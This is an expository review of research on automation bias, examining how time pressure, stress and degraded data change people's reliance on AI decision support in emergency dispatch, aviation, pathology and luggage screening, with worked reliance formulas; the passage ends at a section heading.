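# How stress and emergencies change people's reliance on AI decision support

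## What automation bias is and what an emergency changes

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence and judgment of it. Psychologists began to describe it in the 1990s, in studies of aircraft cockpits. It now concerns anyone who works with a decision support system, which is software that provides information, alerts or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. Emergency dispatchers, clinicians, crisis managers and soldiers use such systems, often with little time and a great deal at stake. It is not obvious whether that pressure makes them follow the software more, follow it less, or just check it less carefully.

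From September 2018 to December 2019, Copenhagen's emergency medical service ran a machine-learning model on incoming calls, in a trial described in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). Every second during a call, the model recalculated the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. If this passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore it, or accept it and immediately send an ambulance and a second vehicle with a physician on board. The software did not explain its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, so the dispatcher could check an alert only against the call itself. Of the 2,581 calls assigned to the alert group, 82% involved no confirmed cardiac arrest.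 But dispatchers also miss up to a quarter of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests in the first call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, and these patients need chest compressions at once.

Such software has since spread. Seattle's fire department began using a system from the company Corti on all its medical 911 calls in December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*). Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The share that use AI to alert someone who has only seconds to act may be much lower, because the 42% includes centres that are only evaluating AI, and respondents wanted it to start with routine jobs such as transcription and translation.

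### The errors and their names

Suppose the alert appears just after the caller has said that the patient is sitting up and talking. A dispatcher who sends the resuscitation team without asking another question makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from a machine. Suppose instead that the patient is in cardiac arrest but the model misses it, and the dispatcher, seeing no alert, treats the call as a faint. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

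Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, use the older terms "misuse" and "disuse" for these. All these labels depend on how the case turns out, which the dispatcher cannot know in advance. A Copenhagen dispatcher who follows every alert acts on wrong advice about four times in five but may still be deciding well, since sending an unneeded ambulance usually does much less harm than leaving a cardiac arrest untreated. The distinguishing feature of automation bias is a failure to check the advice against other evidence when that evidence and the time to check it were available.

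Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the term "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause for an error and so lead to the wrong remedy, typically more training or a new procedure, when the error may have come from some other mechanism. It is safest to read the term as a description of what a person did, leaving open why they did it.

Complacency, a related idea, occurs when a person stops watching the machine closely enough and performance suffers. Researchers disagree about whether it differs from automation bias or is the same lapse of attention.

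Trust needs more care, because many studies measure it in place of behaviour. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and one is exposed to the consequences. Reliance is how far a person's decisions actually follow the machine's advice. The two come apart in both directions. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, cite operators who reported high trust and then chose manual control, and others who reported low trust and leaned on a poor system anyway, particularly when they had a lot to do. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about what a busy dispatcher will do. (Drnec and colleagues also narrow the word "reliance" to taking the absence of an alarm as an all-clear, and call acting on an alarm "compliance". The split is useful, since frequent false alarms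 wear down the second and frequent misses the first.)

### The cockpit experiments

Airlines and regulators automated cockpits largely to reduce human error. Kathleen Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, argued that the aids also created opportunities for new kinds of errors. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this by comparing people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details the procedure for an experiment with the same design and error rates.

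Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. While using a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, they had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge ran into its red zone, 100 events in all. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and named the correct response. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students beforehand that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map never were.

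Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), even though a perfectly accurate gauge on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six. They over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Students who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors.

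Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a related simulation, of flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in which professional pilots did no better. When a false message indicated an engine fire, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A second crew member may not help much either. In another experiment in Skitka's report, two-person student crews made as many errors as students flying alone.

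Unlike the engine fire, the student experiment did not present even a nominal emergency. Nobody was in danger, and although a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if no one responded, both groups had the same time limit. Skitka and colleagues showed that an aid can make people miss what they would otherwise have seen. They did not vary pressure, so their error rates cannot be used to measure what pressure adds.

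### From cockpit aids to present AI

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to early 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the studies were in health care and five in national security. The studies most often detected automation bias by counting how often people agreed with a wrong recommendation. This method detects commission errors well, but it detects omission errors only when the software gives an explicit all-clear. Errors like that of a dispatcher who relaxes because no alert has appeared are therefore harder to find in this literature than in the cockpit studies.

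Automation bias can greatly reduce accuracy. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that the review covers, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's score was wrong. Highly experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Romeo and Conti treat complacency and automation bias as one thing for simplicity. They find that trust and task difficulty are the main drivers, and that workload and time pressure add to both. They also give weight to how hard the advice is to check, which I think is where radiology differs from the cockpit. Skitka's students could settle any doubt by glancing at a gauge, but a radiologist checking an AI's reading of a mammogram has to read the mammogram, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

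Some researchers doubt that automation bias is the right name for how experts respond to AI advice. In three of the reviewed studies, including one of 124 police officers, people accepted advice that matched what they already thought and resisted the rest, which is ordinary confirmation bias. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias doesn't explain why radiologists in another study followed AI advice even though they rated it as poor.

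### How researchers measure reliance

Suppose a clinician working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right. The software is wrong on 20 of those 80, and after seeing its advice the clinician gives up the correct answer in five. Researchers call each of these five a negative consultation. The five cases are 5% of all 100 cases, about 6% of the 80 correct first judgements, and 25% of the 20 that wrong advice could have overturned. Because the same behaviour can produce any of these percentages, a reported rate means little without its denominator.

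*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an automation bias rate of 7%. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 cases, an expert was right alone but wrong after seeing wrong AI advice. The 7% is the share of those cases among all 560 judgements made with AI, including the many in which the AI was right or the first answer was already wrong. The rate must be higher among cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong. However, no group did the second round without AI, so some of the 38 answers may have changed anyway.

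For estimates on a scale there is a finer measure, the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, set out. With *I* for the first estimate, *A* for the advice and *F* for the final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Suppose a fire officer thinks 40 people are inside a building, the software estimates 80, and the officer settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.25, so the officer moved a quarter of the way toward the software's estimate. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. If the officer moves away from the advice and drops to 30, the weight is −0.25. If the officer's first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined. People move about 0.3 of the way on average, according to earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. General practitioners with an AI tool for cancer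 risk moved about 0.54 of the way.

None of these figures is good or bad in itself. The officer adjusted the estimate too little if 78 people are in the building and too much if 42 are. Both the weight of advice and the count of negative consultations also require a first judgement made without the machine, and a dispatcher who sees an alert during a call has usually not recorded one.

The remaining comparison is between the person with the machine and each of them alone. In Skitka's experiment, unaided students responded correctly to 83.68 of the 100 events, aided students to 88.67, and the aid by itself to 88. Adding a student with access to perfect gauges therefore improved on the aid by less than one event in 100, which a study would miss if it left out the machine-alone figure. The students caught between five and six of the aid's twelve failures but made errors on about five of the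 events it had got right, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

### What "emergency" bundles together

People use "in an emergency" to describe at least seven different conditions, each of which can occur without most of the others.

| Condition | What it is | Where it can occur largely by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Less time than the person would need to decide with ordinary care | A computer exercise with a countdown |
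| Acute stress | A short, intense bodily and mental response to threat or overload | A trapped firefighter waiting for rescue |
| Workload | Many or difficult tasks competing for attention | A busy but routine shift in a control room |
| Fatigue | Reduced capacity after long work or lost sleep | The last hour of a quiet night shift |
| High stakes | Severe consequences if the decision is wrong | A cancer team that takes a week over a treatment plan |
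| Novelty | A situation outside the person's experience, and perhaps outside the software's training data | A clinic's first case of a rare but mild disease |
| Degraded data | Data that are incomplete, late, outdated or unrepresentative | A faulty sensor on a calm day |

A countdown, fatigue and degraded data affect different parts of a decision. The countdown limits how much a person can check, however willing they are. Fatigue wears down the person without changing the time available. Degraded data change the advice itself, so a dispatcher who relies on the software as much as they did yesterday will make more errors today, even though their psychology hasn't changed.

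This is why a study of one condition does not cover the rest. Rosbach and colleagues created time pressure with a ten-second countdown in a web-based task, but they note that pathologists ordinarily feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, which is closer to workload. Their participants were not frightened or short of sleep, and their answers did not affect any patient's treatment. Researchers also cannot add up the results of separate studies, because the conditions may interact. A tired person might cope with a deadline or with an unusual case but fail when both come together. Seven conditions, each present or absent, make 128 combinations, and an experiment that varies only time pressure and the presence of AI covers two of them.

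Researchers disagree about whether high stakes, one row of the table, increase automation bias. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk is not a significant factor, but their evidence is thin. They point out that consumers also over-rely on algorithms for trivial choices, which shows that the bias can arise without risk but not whether risk makes it stronger. The one experiment on risk that they discuss, with 40 participants, found that the high-risk group trusted an imperfect alarm system more, especially under heavy load. Drnec and colleagues, drawing on older literature, say that automation bias and complacency both tend to increase where workload and consequences are high.

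Degraded data is the emergency condition least like the original experiments. Skitka's students always had a correct gauge to look at, and the experimenters had told them it was correct. A crisis manager whose flood sensors have lost power has reason to doubt both the advice and the instruments for checking it, which often rely on the same faulty source.

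## Why stress might raise reliance on a machine, and why it might lower it

Psychologists have reasons to expect that a frightened or hurried person will either rely on software more or ignore it. Most of these reasons come from research on attention, memory and habit in which nobody received advice from a machine, so they are predictions when applied to a dispatcher or a crisis manager. Several could lead to either more or less reliance, depending on what the person noticed or decided first.

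### Why reliance might rise

Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, proposed that strong emotion reduces the range of cues a person uses. This helps on simple tasks, where the lost cues are mostly irrelevant. It hurts performance on tasks that require many cues at once, as Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*. Judging an emergency call requires many cues at once. If a flashing alert is among the few things a frightened dispatcher still notices, the dispatcher may follow it and miss the caller saying that the patient is sitting up. But the dispatcher could just as well focus on the caller's voice and miss the alert. Narrowed attention therefore raises reliance only when the machine's output is the most prominent cue.

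The review *Myths of trauma memory* reports considerable support for the narrowing of attention, but researchers dispute its cause. Most readers of Easterbrook attribute it to arousal, though Sørensen and Barratt (2014) point out in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?* that he wrote of a drive to withdraw. A horrific sight may instead both draw attention and cause the emotion, in which case the finding may not apply to a dispatcher in a quiet control room, who sees nothing horrific.

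Checking advice also takes working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and update it. A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert has to hold the alert, the patient's temperature and a recent blood result in mind to see whether they conflict. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Acute stress lowered working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations, which would put the average stressed person at roughly the 42nd percentile of unstressed people. The drop was 0.3 on tasks with a high memory load and close to zero on the others. Stress should therefore impair complicated checks the most and have little effect on checks that take one glance at a gauge.

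An experiment on 42 young pilots seems to contradict this, but the two results are compatible. In *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024) put half of the pilots through a filmed interview and mental arithmetic in front of two stern examiners. The stressed pilots did no worse on a memory task afterwards, and at medium difficulty they were slightly more accurate (95% against 92%). The hardest version required them to compare each digit with the one shown two places earlier, and Shields and colleagues count such a task as high load only from three places. Milder, everyday stress had no significant link to working memory in *The impact of stress on cognitive performance in remote smartphone-based assessments*, but people who felt more stressed than usual answered a speed task faster and less accurately, which would fit someone cutting a check short.

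Shields and colleagues also found that stress made people worse at ignoring distracting information and better at holding back a ready response. A stressed clinician might find it harder to disregard a wrong recommendation on the screen, but easier to stop before clicking "accept". Laboratory memory tasks can't show which effect would be stronger.

Stress may also make people act more from habit. In 2009 and 2010 the psychologists Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf published two experiments in which volunteers learned to choose symbols that delivered sips of chocolate milk or orange juice, then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. The experimenters stressed some of the volunteers by having them hold a hand in ice water, and these volunteers tended to keep choosing the symbol for the food they no longer wanted. By analogy, a stressed clinician who has accepted hundreds of correct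 alerts might accept the next one too, even after learning that a sensor has failed.

This is the weakest of the explanations, because later experiments have mostly failed to confirm a general shift. In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both studies with 80 and 95 participants and found no difference between stressed and unstressed participants. But the unstressed participants also kept choosing the unwanted food, so there was no deliberate control for stress to disrupt. Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) did not have that problem in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control after acute stress*. They drilled 129 people in responses to pictures, almost a hundred times per picture, and then asked for responses that sometimes clashed with the drilled ones. Stress made no difference.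 By contrast, *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reports that stress weakened the brain's representation of an action's result and strengthened its representation of the action itself.

Even if stress does make people fall back on habit, whether they then rely on a machine more or less depends on the habit. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital*, and one paramedic said that under stress "we follow the level of our training". Someone trained to feel for a pulse before believing a monitor would still check the pulse first.

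The last reason to expect more reliance requires no theory of emotion. Checking takes time and effort, and both are scarcer in an emergency. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out the problem alone at an effort cost λ. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the person does best to accept whenever

$$p_{AI} > p_{H} - \lambda$$

where *p*<sub>AI</sub> is the chance that the AI is right and *p*<sub>H</sub> the chance that the person would be right alone. Suppose a clinician would be right 85% of the time. With λ at 0.02, the clinician should accept advice from software that is right more than 83% of the time. If a crowded ward raises λ to 0.15, software that is right 71% of the time will do. The clinician now follows a worse judge than themselves without having misjudged anything.

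*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds a fixed time limit. When time is tight, a worker may not have enough to do the task by hand or to check the AI's work carefully, so even workers who would otherwise avoid the AI hand the task over. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise treats over-reliance as a strategic choice. It suggests that AI explanations have often failed to help because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. Some of these choices are conscious. Drnec and colleagues note that busy operators often decide to rely on automation they know is imperfect.

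### Why reliance might fall

Stress may make people cling to a conclusion they have already reached. Shields and colleagues pooled six studies of mental flexibility and found that stress made people 0.3 standard deviations worse at switching between rules or ways of thinking. A dispatcher who decides in the first seconds of a call that the caller is describing a faint could stick with that judgment even after the software flags a cardiac arrest.

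Confidence should strengthen the effect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who trusted themselves more than the automation tended to disregard its advice, particularly in familiar settings. The more confident pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues also relied on the AI slightly less. Stakes may matter too. In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, people searching images used an aid more when the experimenters labelled the task difficult, but relied more on themselves when a difficult task also carried a higher reward. An emergency is usually both difficult and high-stakes, so these two influences would oppose each other.

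Experts have a better reason to rely on their own judgment. The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders seldom compared options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, thought of an action that usually works, and ran through it mentally before acting. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. It is fast, so a deadline that forces a novice to rely on software may leave an expert with time to spare. But it is weak when a case is misleading. One ambulance clinician told Hou and colleagues of arriving at calls for abdominal pain and finding a full cardiac arrest. An expert who recognises the wrong pattern may reject advice that would have corrected the mistake.

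Finally, people with too much to take in may not look at another source. Advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts what the person would have done, and *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues that working through such a contradiction takes experts so long that some stop using the advice. Hou and colleagues likewise report that emergency staff often disregard tools they find cumbersome. Their interviewees struggle with conflicting information even before AI is involved, such as a radio message describing an unresponsive patient, followed seconds later by a written note about seizures.

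This last argument and the earlier one about the effort of checking start from the same fact but lead to opposite conclusions. Accepting advice unread and ignoring it both save the effort of comparing it with other evidence. Which one a hurried person does probably depends on what happens by default. Following the software is easier if it sends an ambulance unless the dispatcher objects, while ignoring it is easier if the dispatcher has to open a window to see the recommendation.

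### How experiments could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions if researchers vary something besides the pressure itself.

| Explanation | What to vary | Expected result under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed attention | Whether the advice or the contrary evidence is more prominent | People look at fewer sources and follow the more prominent one |
| Reduced working memory | How many facts a check requires | People catch fewer wrong recommendations when the check is complicated, but not when it takes one glance |
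| Habit | Whether people practised accepting advice or checking it | Each group does more of what it practised, even after a warning that the software has become unreliable |
| Cost of verification | How long a check takes | Reliance rises with a deadline and falls when checks are quicker, while fear with ample time changes little |
| Fixation on a first reading | Whether people decide before or after seeing the advice | Those who decided first resist right and wrong advice alike |
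| Pattern recognition | Expertise, and how typical the case is | Experts follow advice less than novices, including in untypical cases where the advice is right |
| Ignoring a further source | Whether the advice appears by itself or people must open it | People open it less often |

Such experiments must include both right and wrong advice. If all the advice is wrong, someone who ignores the software completely looks the same as someone who checks it carefully. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) avoids this problem by defining appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Measuring it means tracking how often people overrule right advice and, separately, how often they catch wrong advice.

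### When following the machine is reasonable

For a choice between two options, such as sending a resuscitation team or not, those two rates determine how often the person ends up right:

$$\text{accuracy} = a(1 - f) + (1 - a)d$$

Here *a* is the share of advice that is right, *f* is the share of right advice that the person overrules, and *d* is the share of wrong advice that the person catches. The first term covers right advice the person follows, and the second covers wrong advice the person corrects. Someone who follows every recommendation has *f* = 0 and *d* = 0, so their accuracy is *a*.

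Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clinician overrules 5% of correct advice (*f* = 0.05) whether calm or under pressure. The clinician catches 60% of wrong advice when calm (*d* = 0.6) but only 20% under pressure (*d* = 0.2).

| Share of advice that is right (*a*) | Accuracy when calm | Accuracy when pressed | Accuracy when following everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
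| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

When the software is right 80% of the time, pressure lowers the clinician's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.80. If the emergency also degrades the data, so that only 60% of the advice is right, pressure lowers accuracy from 0.81 to 0.65. Although the clinician under pressure checks equally badly in both cases, the loss from reduced checking doubles from 8 points to 16 because there is twice as much wrong advice to catch.

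The top row shows the opposite problem. Software that is right 95% of the time is more accurate alone than when even a calm clinician checks it. The clinician catches 60% of the software's few errors, which raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, but wrongly overrules 5% of its many right answers, which lowers it by almost 5.

More generally, checking beats following everything only when

$$a < \frac{d}{d + f}$$

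In the example, this limit is about 0.92 for the calm clinician and 0.80 for the one under pressure. If the software is right 90% of the time, the calm clinician should check it and the one under pressure should follow it. A study that recorded only their behaviour would show more reliance under pressure, which looks like automation bias even though both clinicians acted sensibly.

The numbers are invented but plausible. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment overruled about 6% of the aid's right answers and caught about 47% of its failures. Those rates put the limit at 0.89, just above the aid's accuracy of 0.88.

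Ignoring the software can also be reasonable. A person who is right 70% of the time alone would do better than the clinician under pressure in the bottom row, who is right only 65% of the time with the software's help. According to earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues, automation may become worse than none when its reliability falls below roughly 70 to 75%. Under the formula, this threshold depends on how well someone does unaided, so the range is probably best treated as an average over particular tasks and people.

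### Where the assumptions fail

The example assumes that pressure changes only how much wrong advice the clinician catches. But someone who checks less may also overrule less right advice. If *f* fell to zero, a clinician under pressure using 80% reliable software would reach an accuracy of 0.84, recovering half of what pressure had taken away. Fixating on a first reading would instead lead the clinician to overrule more right advice. If *f* rose to 0.20, accuracy would fall to 0.68, well below the 0.80 of the software alone.

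It also assumes that people catch the same share of errors however good the advice is. Highly reliable software can make people complacent, so they may catch few of its rare failures. Bad data can raise the share caught if it produces an absurd recommendation, or lower it if the recommendation is plausible and the clinician's own display depends on the same failed sensor.

With more than two options, catching an error doesn't guarantee the right answer. A doctor who correctly rejects one of five possible diagnoses can still pick a wrong one from the other four, so *d* would have to count only the errors that the doctor both catches and corrects.

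Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally and leaves out delay. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a cardiac arrest is 20 times as harmful as sending a team for nothing. A dispatcher should then act on any alert with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being right, or about 5%. Well over 5% of the calls in the Copenhagen alert group involved a confirmed arrest, so following the alerts could still be right even though most were false. The minute a check takes may also harm the patient, which strengthens the case for acting at once. The same reasoning favours checking before an irreversible action, such as firing on a suspected enemy, because a false alarm may then be the worse mistake.

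A choice that is reasonable for the worker can still be bad for everyone else. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a worker with no time to check makes the best choice available, but the institution may still be worse off than if it had allowed more time, so the worker's rational choice doesn't show that the staffing level is right.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that people know how reliable the software is. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told three groups that an aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, when it was right 75% of the time for all of them. The groups told 60% and 75% underestimated its reliability, so even people given the correct figure got it wrong. Reliability is harder to judge in an emergency because it can change before anyone has measured it. A dispatcher who has learned over months of ordinary calls that the software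 is right 95% of the time has good reason to stop checking it. If a flood cuts that to 60%, the dispatcher will keep following the software until the errors become obvious, and will be right 60% of the time instead of the 81% that calm checking would have achieved.

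## Experiments that limit the time to decide

A time limit is the easiest part of an emergency to reproduce in a laboratory. Researchers have imposed time limits on pathologists, novice baggage screeners and online workers, mostly to test the prediction that people short of time check a machine's advice less and follow it more. Several experiments support this prediction, but the effects are often small, and some of the measures reflect other things besides reliance.

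### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues had professionals do a task from their own work, which is rare in this research. The 28 experts estimated tumour-cell percentages alone and with the AI, each time with a countdown for half of the images. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same experiment and explains how the team chose the time limit. They calculated that entering an answer takes about seven seconds and set the limit at ten, the average time of the fastest person in a pilot test. After three quarters of that time, the image and the AI's advice blurred. Experts could still type an answer after the countdown ended, so it limited their viewing time more than their thinking time.

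The advice came from a working cell-detection model, which the researchers had trained on only one of the three image collections in the experiment. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts' estimates missed the true percentage by these amounts on average, in percentage points:

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
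| Expert with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI improved the estimates overall. The countdown seems to have worsened them less when people had the AI (0.5 points versus 1.7), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Although the AI's advice brought estimates closer to the truth on average, it moved more of them to the wrong side of the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing than to the right side. Experts followed the AI across that threshold in 67 of 560 judgements. Doing so corrected a mistake in 29 of them and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 are 7% of all judgements, which is the rate of automation bias.

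Time pressure raised the average weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.54. For scale, a step down in professional experience, say from 10–15 years to 5–10, went with a rise of the same size. The figure needs some care, because Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the measure that ignores direction:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

The letters mean the same as before. For the fire officer who dropped from 40 to 30 after the software estimated 80, the ordinary weight of advice was −0.25. The variant gives 10 / (50 + 10), or 0.17, which looks like mild reliance. The variant counts any change between the two sessions, including random variation, so it would rise if time pressure merely made answers more erratic.

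A regression that takes direction into account also suggests that reliance on the AI increased under the countdown. The influence of the AI's estimate on the final answer rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the influence of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Some of that shift may also come from noise, because a hasty first estimate predicts the same expert's answer two weeks later less well, with or without an AI. The most likely explanation is still a small increase in reliance.

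### Why the errors grew but did not multiply

Experts gave up a right answer after wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 judgements each. But their final estimates in those cases were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points) than without it (19.4 points).

Greater reliance can produce this pattern because an estimate already on the wrong side of the threshold can move further from the truth without adding to the count of errors. Suppose 20% of the cells are tumour cells, the expert first says 15%, and the AI says 60%. An expert who gives the AI a weight of 0.48 ends at about 37%, and one who gives it 0.54 ends at about 39%. Both are on the wrong side of the 25% threshold, so each counts as one error, though the second is larger. In this example any weight above 0.22 crosses the threshold, so the countdown would change the count only for experts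 whose weight was already close to 0.22.

Greater reliance on the AI cannot fully explain the increase in error. In their first report of the experiment, Rosbach and colleagues give the weight of advice within the 38 cases as 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. If the AI and the expert start 45 points apart, an extra weight of 0.07 adds about 3 points of error, but the observed increase was more than 8. Hurried experts may have made worse estimates. The difference may also be due to chance, because the errors varied so much from case to case that, with 19 cases in each group, a difference of 8 points has a standard error of about 6.

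The finding that the frequency did not change is no more certain. With 280 judgements in each condition, the true rate under time pressure could be about four percentage points higher or lower than the rate without it. An increase from 7% to 10% would matter a great deal in a hospital, and this experiment would probably not have detected it. Rosbach and colleagues name the small number of cases as a possible reason for finding no change.

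### When the expert and the machine make the same mistake

Counting overturned answers leaves out cases in which the expert was wrong from the start. If the AI is wrong in the same direction, its advice reassures the expert, and researchers call this false confirmation. The AI then fails as a second opinion, because two judges help each other only when their errors differ.

Rosbach and colleagues studied false confirmation by analysing final answers that missed the truth by more than five points. When the AI had erred in the same direction as the expert and was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, it influenced the final answer more than twice as much as the expert's own estimate did (0.60 against 0.25). These two figures are rough, because the influences of two nearly equal estimates are hard to separate statistically. When the AI was further away, the expert's own estimate counted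 slightly more (0.47 against 0.43). Experts were wrong in both sets of cases, but they were more confident when the AI agreed with them (3.87 against 3.24 on a five-point scale).

Experts held to their first estimates less with the countdown than without it. The researchers had expected the reverse, on the theory that hurried people fall back on what they already believe. Without the countdown, each extra point of distance between the expert's first estimate and the AI's left the final answer 0.65 points further from the AI's, compared with 0.56 points with the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias took over from confirmation bias, so that hurried experts accepted advice whether or not it matched their own view.

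There is a simpler reading. Suppose an expert always moves the same share *w* of the way towards the AI, however near or far it is. Then

$$F - A = (1 - w)(I - A)$$

and the share of the distance that remains is always 1 − *w*. A fall from 0.65 to 0.56 is exactly what appears if *w* rises from 0.35 to 0.44. On this reading the result is the increase in reliance measured a second time, and says nothing about confirmation. Rosbach and colleagues saw that a fixed weight could produce such a link, and they compared near and distant advice in order to rule it out. But they made that comparison only for all answers together, not for hurried and unhurried answers separately. Whether time pressure weakens false confirmation therefore remains open.

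### Searching images for a target

Researchers can measure verification more directly in search tasks, because they can record how much of an image someone inspects before answering. In two experiments reported in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey asked participants to find target letters in a simulated medical image. Participants worked either alone or with a highly reliable aid, and uncovered the image piece by piece with the mouse.

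Participants searched the images less when they were short of time, and also when they had the aid. Time pressure made unaided participants worse at telling whether an image contained a target, but it didn't have this effect on participants with the aid. Their performance held up despite less searching because the advice they failed to check was usually right.

Even so, participants with the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone, whatever the time pressure. They must have introduced more errors than they corrected. Someone who measured only how much participants searched would have concluded that they had automation bias, yet they would have scored higher if they had followed the aid more closely.

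In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), participants screened X-rays of luggage and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each one. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with an unreliable one. The shorter limit did not improve results, although earlier research had suggested it might, by pushing people to rely on an aid that is better than they are. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter limit hurt everyone's performance, but when the advice came afterward, it hurt only people who had no aid. People working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

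Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) describe a similar task more fully in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. They had 45 novices look for guns and knives in 240 X-rayed bags. One group had five seconds per bag and the other had ten. Everyone had an aid for half of the bags. The aid was right 85% of the time, and in every 60 bags it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon. The researchers warned participants that it could make both kinds of error.

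The shorter time limit cut accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, yet hurried participants depended on the aid no more than the others did. The aid did not help on average, as people got 88.3% of bags right without it and 86.3% with it. Rieger and colleagues conclude that it was fairly sensible not to depend on the aid too much.

That is true of the participants with ten seconds, but less clearly of those with five. The researchers also calculated sensitivity, a score for how well someone separates dangerous bags from harmless ones, regardless of how readily they raise the alarm. Unhurried participants scored 2.81, the aid 2.59 and hurried participants 1.96. The hurried group was thus clearly worse than the aid and had good reason to rely on it more. They were unlikely to notice this, because after each block they saw only their percentage of right answers. On that measure they were barely below the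 aid, whose many false alarms lowered its percentage.

Time pressure lowered accuracy more on bags with a weapon (9.4 points) than on bags without one (4.0 points). Participants uncovered the image faster but stopped searching harmless bags earlier, so they declared bags safe on less evidence. The rules of the experiment probably added to the missed weapons, because failing to answer in time counted as "no threat", which was an error only when the bag held a weapon.

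Earlier experiments found that extreme time pressure made people depend on automation more. Rieger and colleagues suggest that their results differed because the earlier experiments set much tighter time limits and used more reliable aids, and because their own task was easy enough for people to do well unaided.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

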